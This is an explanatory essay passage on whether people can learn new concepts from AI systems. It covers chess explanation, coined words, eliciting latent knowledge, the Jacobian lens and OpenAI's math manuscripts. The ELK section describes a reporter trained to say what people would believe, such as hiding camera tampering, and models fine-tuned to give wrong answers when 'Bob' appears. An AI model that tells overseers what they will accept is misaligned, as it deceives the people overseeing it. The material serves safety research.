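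They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks they cannot yet do alone but can do with help. In their chess example, they imagine an AlphaZero built on a language model. It would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It would then introduce a concept called "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's prototypes could not ask it any questions. Been Kim worked on both papers.

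The examples are all hypothetical, so they don't show that a model can teach people a concept they lack. Kim and colleagues propose ways to test this. If the model can label positions by whether they contain the concept, researchers can test whether the player predicts its labels for new positions. Otherwise, they can measure whether the player's Elo rating rises.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation has drawbacks compared with inspecting a network, mainly that it covers only what the model and the user happen to raise. It could miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to deceive, so they recommend inspection for high-stakes safety work. Inspection also produces something that other people can examine, such as a list of important inputs. Every conversation goes differently, so they suggest that the model write a summary at the end. Controlled experiments are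 also difficult because the user's replies shape the explanation.

Their most damaging admission is that "models do not know why they behave as they do". They compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but struggle to teach the rules. To address this, they propose that the user and the model find the explanation together, with the user asking how the model would respond in various cases. But this comes close to running experiments on the model's behaviour, which people can also do with a system that cannot talk.

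They also imagine researchers changing a model's activations while it describes the effect, as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. The researchers could then compare the model's account with what they had changed, so conversation would supplement inspection of the model's internals.

### Coining words for machine concepts

The name "super_chess_37" reflects an earlier proposal to coin new words for machine concepts, made by John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). For instance, a word for "machine good" would mean whatever the model counts as a good answer, which may differ from what people mean by "good".

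A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. To coin a word for a concept, researchers add one new embedding and collect example answers that exhibit the concept. They then train only the new embedding, until the word produces answers like the examples. In a model with 4 billion parameters and 2,500 numbers per embedding, training sets the 2,500 new numbers and leaves the 4 billion parameters unchanged, so the word has to draw on something the model can already do.

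In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) coined words that control flattery, incorrect answers, text length and some more complex concepts in a model's responses. They then had the model explain the words. It described a word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

To check such explanations, they put each one into a model's prompt and measured whether the model gave the intended kind of answer. Some of the explanations that passed contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model. As with the lessons that taught weaker copies of AlphaZero, passing shows that an explanation works on a model, but a person might still learn nothing from it.

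The concepts that Hewitt and colleagues mention in their summary already had human descriptions, so examples are easy to collect. For a concept that nobody has described, researchers would first have to look inside the network to find examples, as Schut and colleagues did when they used concept vectors to find prototypes. The new word would then make the concept easier to discuss, and the model might be able to produce more examples on request.

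### Telling people what they already believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training a model to answer questions might not make it report what it knows. In its example, people choose plans with good results by using a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever happens. The model may represent the tampering in order to predict the picture, but the tampering is not visible in the picture.

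An obvious solution is to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the model's activations and answers questions about them. People supply the correct answers for cases they understand, and hope that the reporter will also be right about the others. However, a reporter could do well in training either by translating what the model has represented or by working out what a person would conclude from the picture.

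Suppose a camera watches a painting in a museum, and the question is whether the painting is still there.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer people give | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The painting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the painting | An empty wall | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The painting | Yes | No | Yes |

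If the training examples include only the cases in the first two rows, both reporters get full marks. Now suppose that 10 of 1,000 examples are like the last row and fool the people labelling them. The translating reporter scores 990 and the imitating one 1,000, so training favours the imitator. Removing the mislabelled examples only restores the tie. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point and adds that whether the model then tells the truth is a matter of luck. In its example, somebody asks a language model for an important insight, hears that their opponents cause all the world's problems, and is delighted.

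In the museum example, researchers can check the wall and correct the labels so that training favours the translating reporter over the imitator. When only the machine has the knowledge, nobody can supply those correct labels. Translation also becomes harder as the model's concepts move away from human ones, while predicting what people will believe stays about as hard. If training tends to find the simpler solution, it will become more likely to produce the imitator.

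Chess players could face the same problem with an AlphaZero that talks. Suppose it learned to explain its moves from grandmasters' ratings of its explanations. It puts a bishop on g5 to draw a pawn to h6, even though the pawn will then force the bishop back to e3. If asked why, it might say that the move develops a piece, and a grandmaster could well accept that explanation.

Christiano has argued that a partial solution would already help a great deal with safety. According to the summary of his talk in Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, it would be enough to handle "straightforward" cases, in which there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. Camera tampering is such a case, because everyone understands it once they hear about it. Learning new concepts from a model requires a solution for the other cases.

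Examining a model's internals can help when its answers are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still read the correct answer from the middle layers, and the best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts. This shows that a model can represent an answer it does not give, but as with the chess probes, fitting the probes required knowing the correct answers.

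### What a model can put into words

Even a perfectly honest model could report only what it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this limit in the company's Claude models. They developed the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates how a layer's activations affect the words the model may produce later.

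For each layer, they compute

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the list of activations in that layer and h_final is the list in the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the lens then gives every word in the model's vocabulary the score W·J·h, where W is the table that the model uses to turn its last layer into word scores.

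Suppose raising one activation by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt, by 2 in another and by 1 in a third. The average effect is 2, so an activation of 4 contributes 8 to the score. Averaging over prompts picks out words that the model can generally output when such activations are present, even if it is not about to output them.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

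Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside these directions. Gurnee and colleagues took vectors for various concepts and split each into a part that the lens directions could account for and a remainder. The lens part typically made up 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the lens part with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

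Claude also has something like the tacit knowledge Polanyi described. It can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines at about the right column. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers, and changing any counts in the forties to counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens. For one passage the model answered 46, and after the same change it answered 65.

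This supports asking, since the question itself made the information available in words. However, the researchers had to know to ask about line length, and they would not know to ask about a concept nobody has. The lens has the same limitation because it has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary. The researchers describe extensions to phrases, but a concept without any words could still be active without appearing in the lens.

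The study also tested whether the model can report on its own activations. The researchers told it that they might have implanted a thought, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations while it read the prompt. In most trials, the model named the word, so its self-reports can depend on what is active inside it.

Self-reports can also mislead. When the researchers implanted no thought but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected one, the most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt. The answer therefore seems to have reflected something that was active in the model, but wrongly described it as an implanted thought.

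All this evidence comes from the company that makes the model, although the study had some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* how the report changed as they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions.

### 722 manuscripts and the difference between checking and understanding

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, because a proof can be right even if it doesn't reflect how the system found it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on 372 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

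Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

The rest depend on human readers to check them, and some have already turned out to contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but worries about those without a Lean proof.

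A Lean proof establishes that a statement is true, but a mathematician also wants to know why it is true and where else the idea might work. In Schut and colleagues' terms, a proof yields a concept only if another learner can learn something from it that they can use on a new problem. By this standard, some of the manuscripts have so far taught people little. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

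Infobae reports mixed reactions from other mathematicians. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had read cited earlier work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard University saw the release as the beginning of a new era for mathematics. These judgements do not really conflict, because a badly written proof can still settle an important question.

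The manuscripts are the model's explanations, and even experts who use the same vocabulary cannot follow some of them. Outsiders cannot look inside the model to find out more because OpenAI has not released it. The company has published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results, and it plans to fund workshops on understanding the results.

If people understand a proof, they should be able to build on it. In May 2026, OpenAI shared a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Its later post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the disproof has already inspired further work. This is the company's own assessment, but later papers will show whether other mathematicians use the idea.

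Another proof is not available for people to learn from. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

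### When the computer has checked a different proof

A Lean proof does not even guarantee that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple claim, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, although p(0) = 1. Asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, and someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

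They found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One step bounds the first m derivatives of a function. The paper's bound uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the Lean proof's bound uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument differ between the paper and the Lean proof.

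Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters more to people who want to learn from the proof, because they will read the paper and may reuse its intermediate steps, which nobody has checked.

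*Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (November 2026), a paper on a related problem, shows how to reduce the confusion. It lists where the Lean proof takes a different route from the text and states that the formal version does not cover every intermediate estimate. The text was also corrected wherever formalising it had exposed a mistake. This takes extra work, but it lets readers see which parts of the explanation a computer has checked.

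### Deciding whether a result is new

A correct and well-explained result may still not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. This was useful, but the solutions were already part of human knowledge.

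Other results are new combinations of familiar ideas. In one result from OpenAI's model Astra, described in Scientific American, the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Because the earlier ideas were published, people can trace them and judge what the model added.

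Unpublished work makes it much harder to tell how much a model contributed to a discovery. Suppose a laboratory has studied an enzyme for years without publishing anything and shares its findings with a language model. The model's developer then announces that the model helped discover how the enzyme works. A literature search would not reveal how much the model contributed. Experiments could show whether the enzyme works as described, but deciding who deserves credit would require a record of what the laboratory told the model and what the model added.

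The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Willison (2026) quotes Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour of promising work can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep their ideas to themselves. If they do, it will be harder to tell what people already knew when a machine produced a result.
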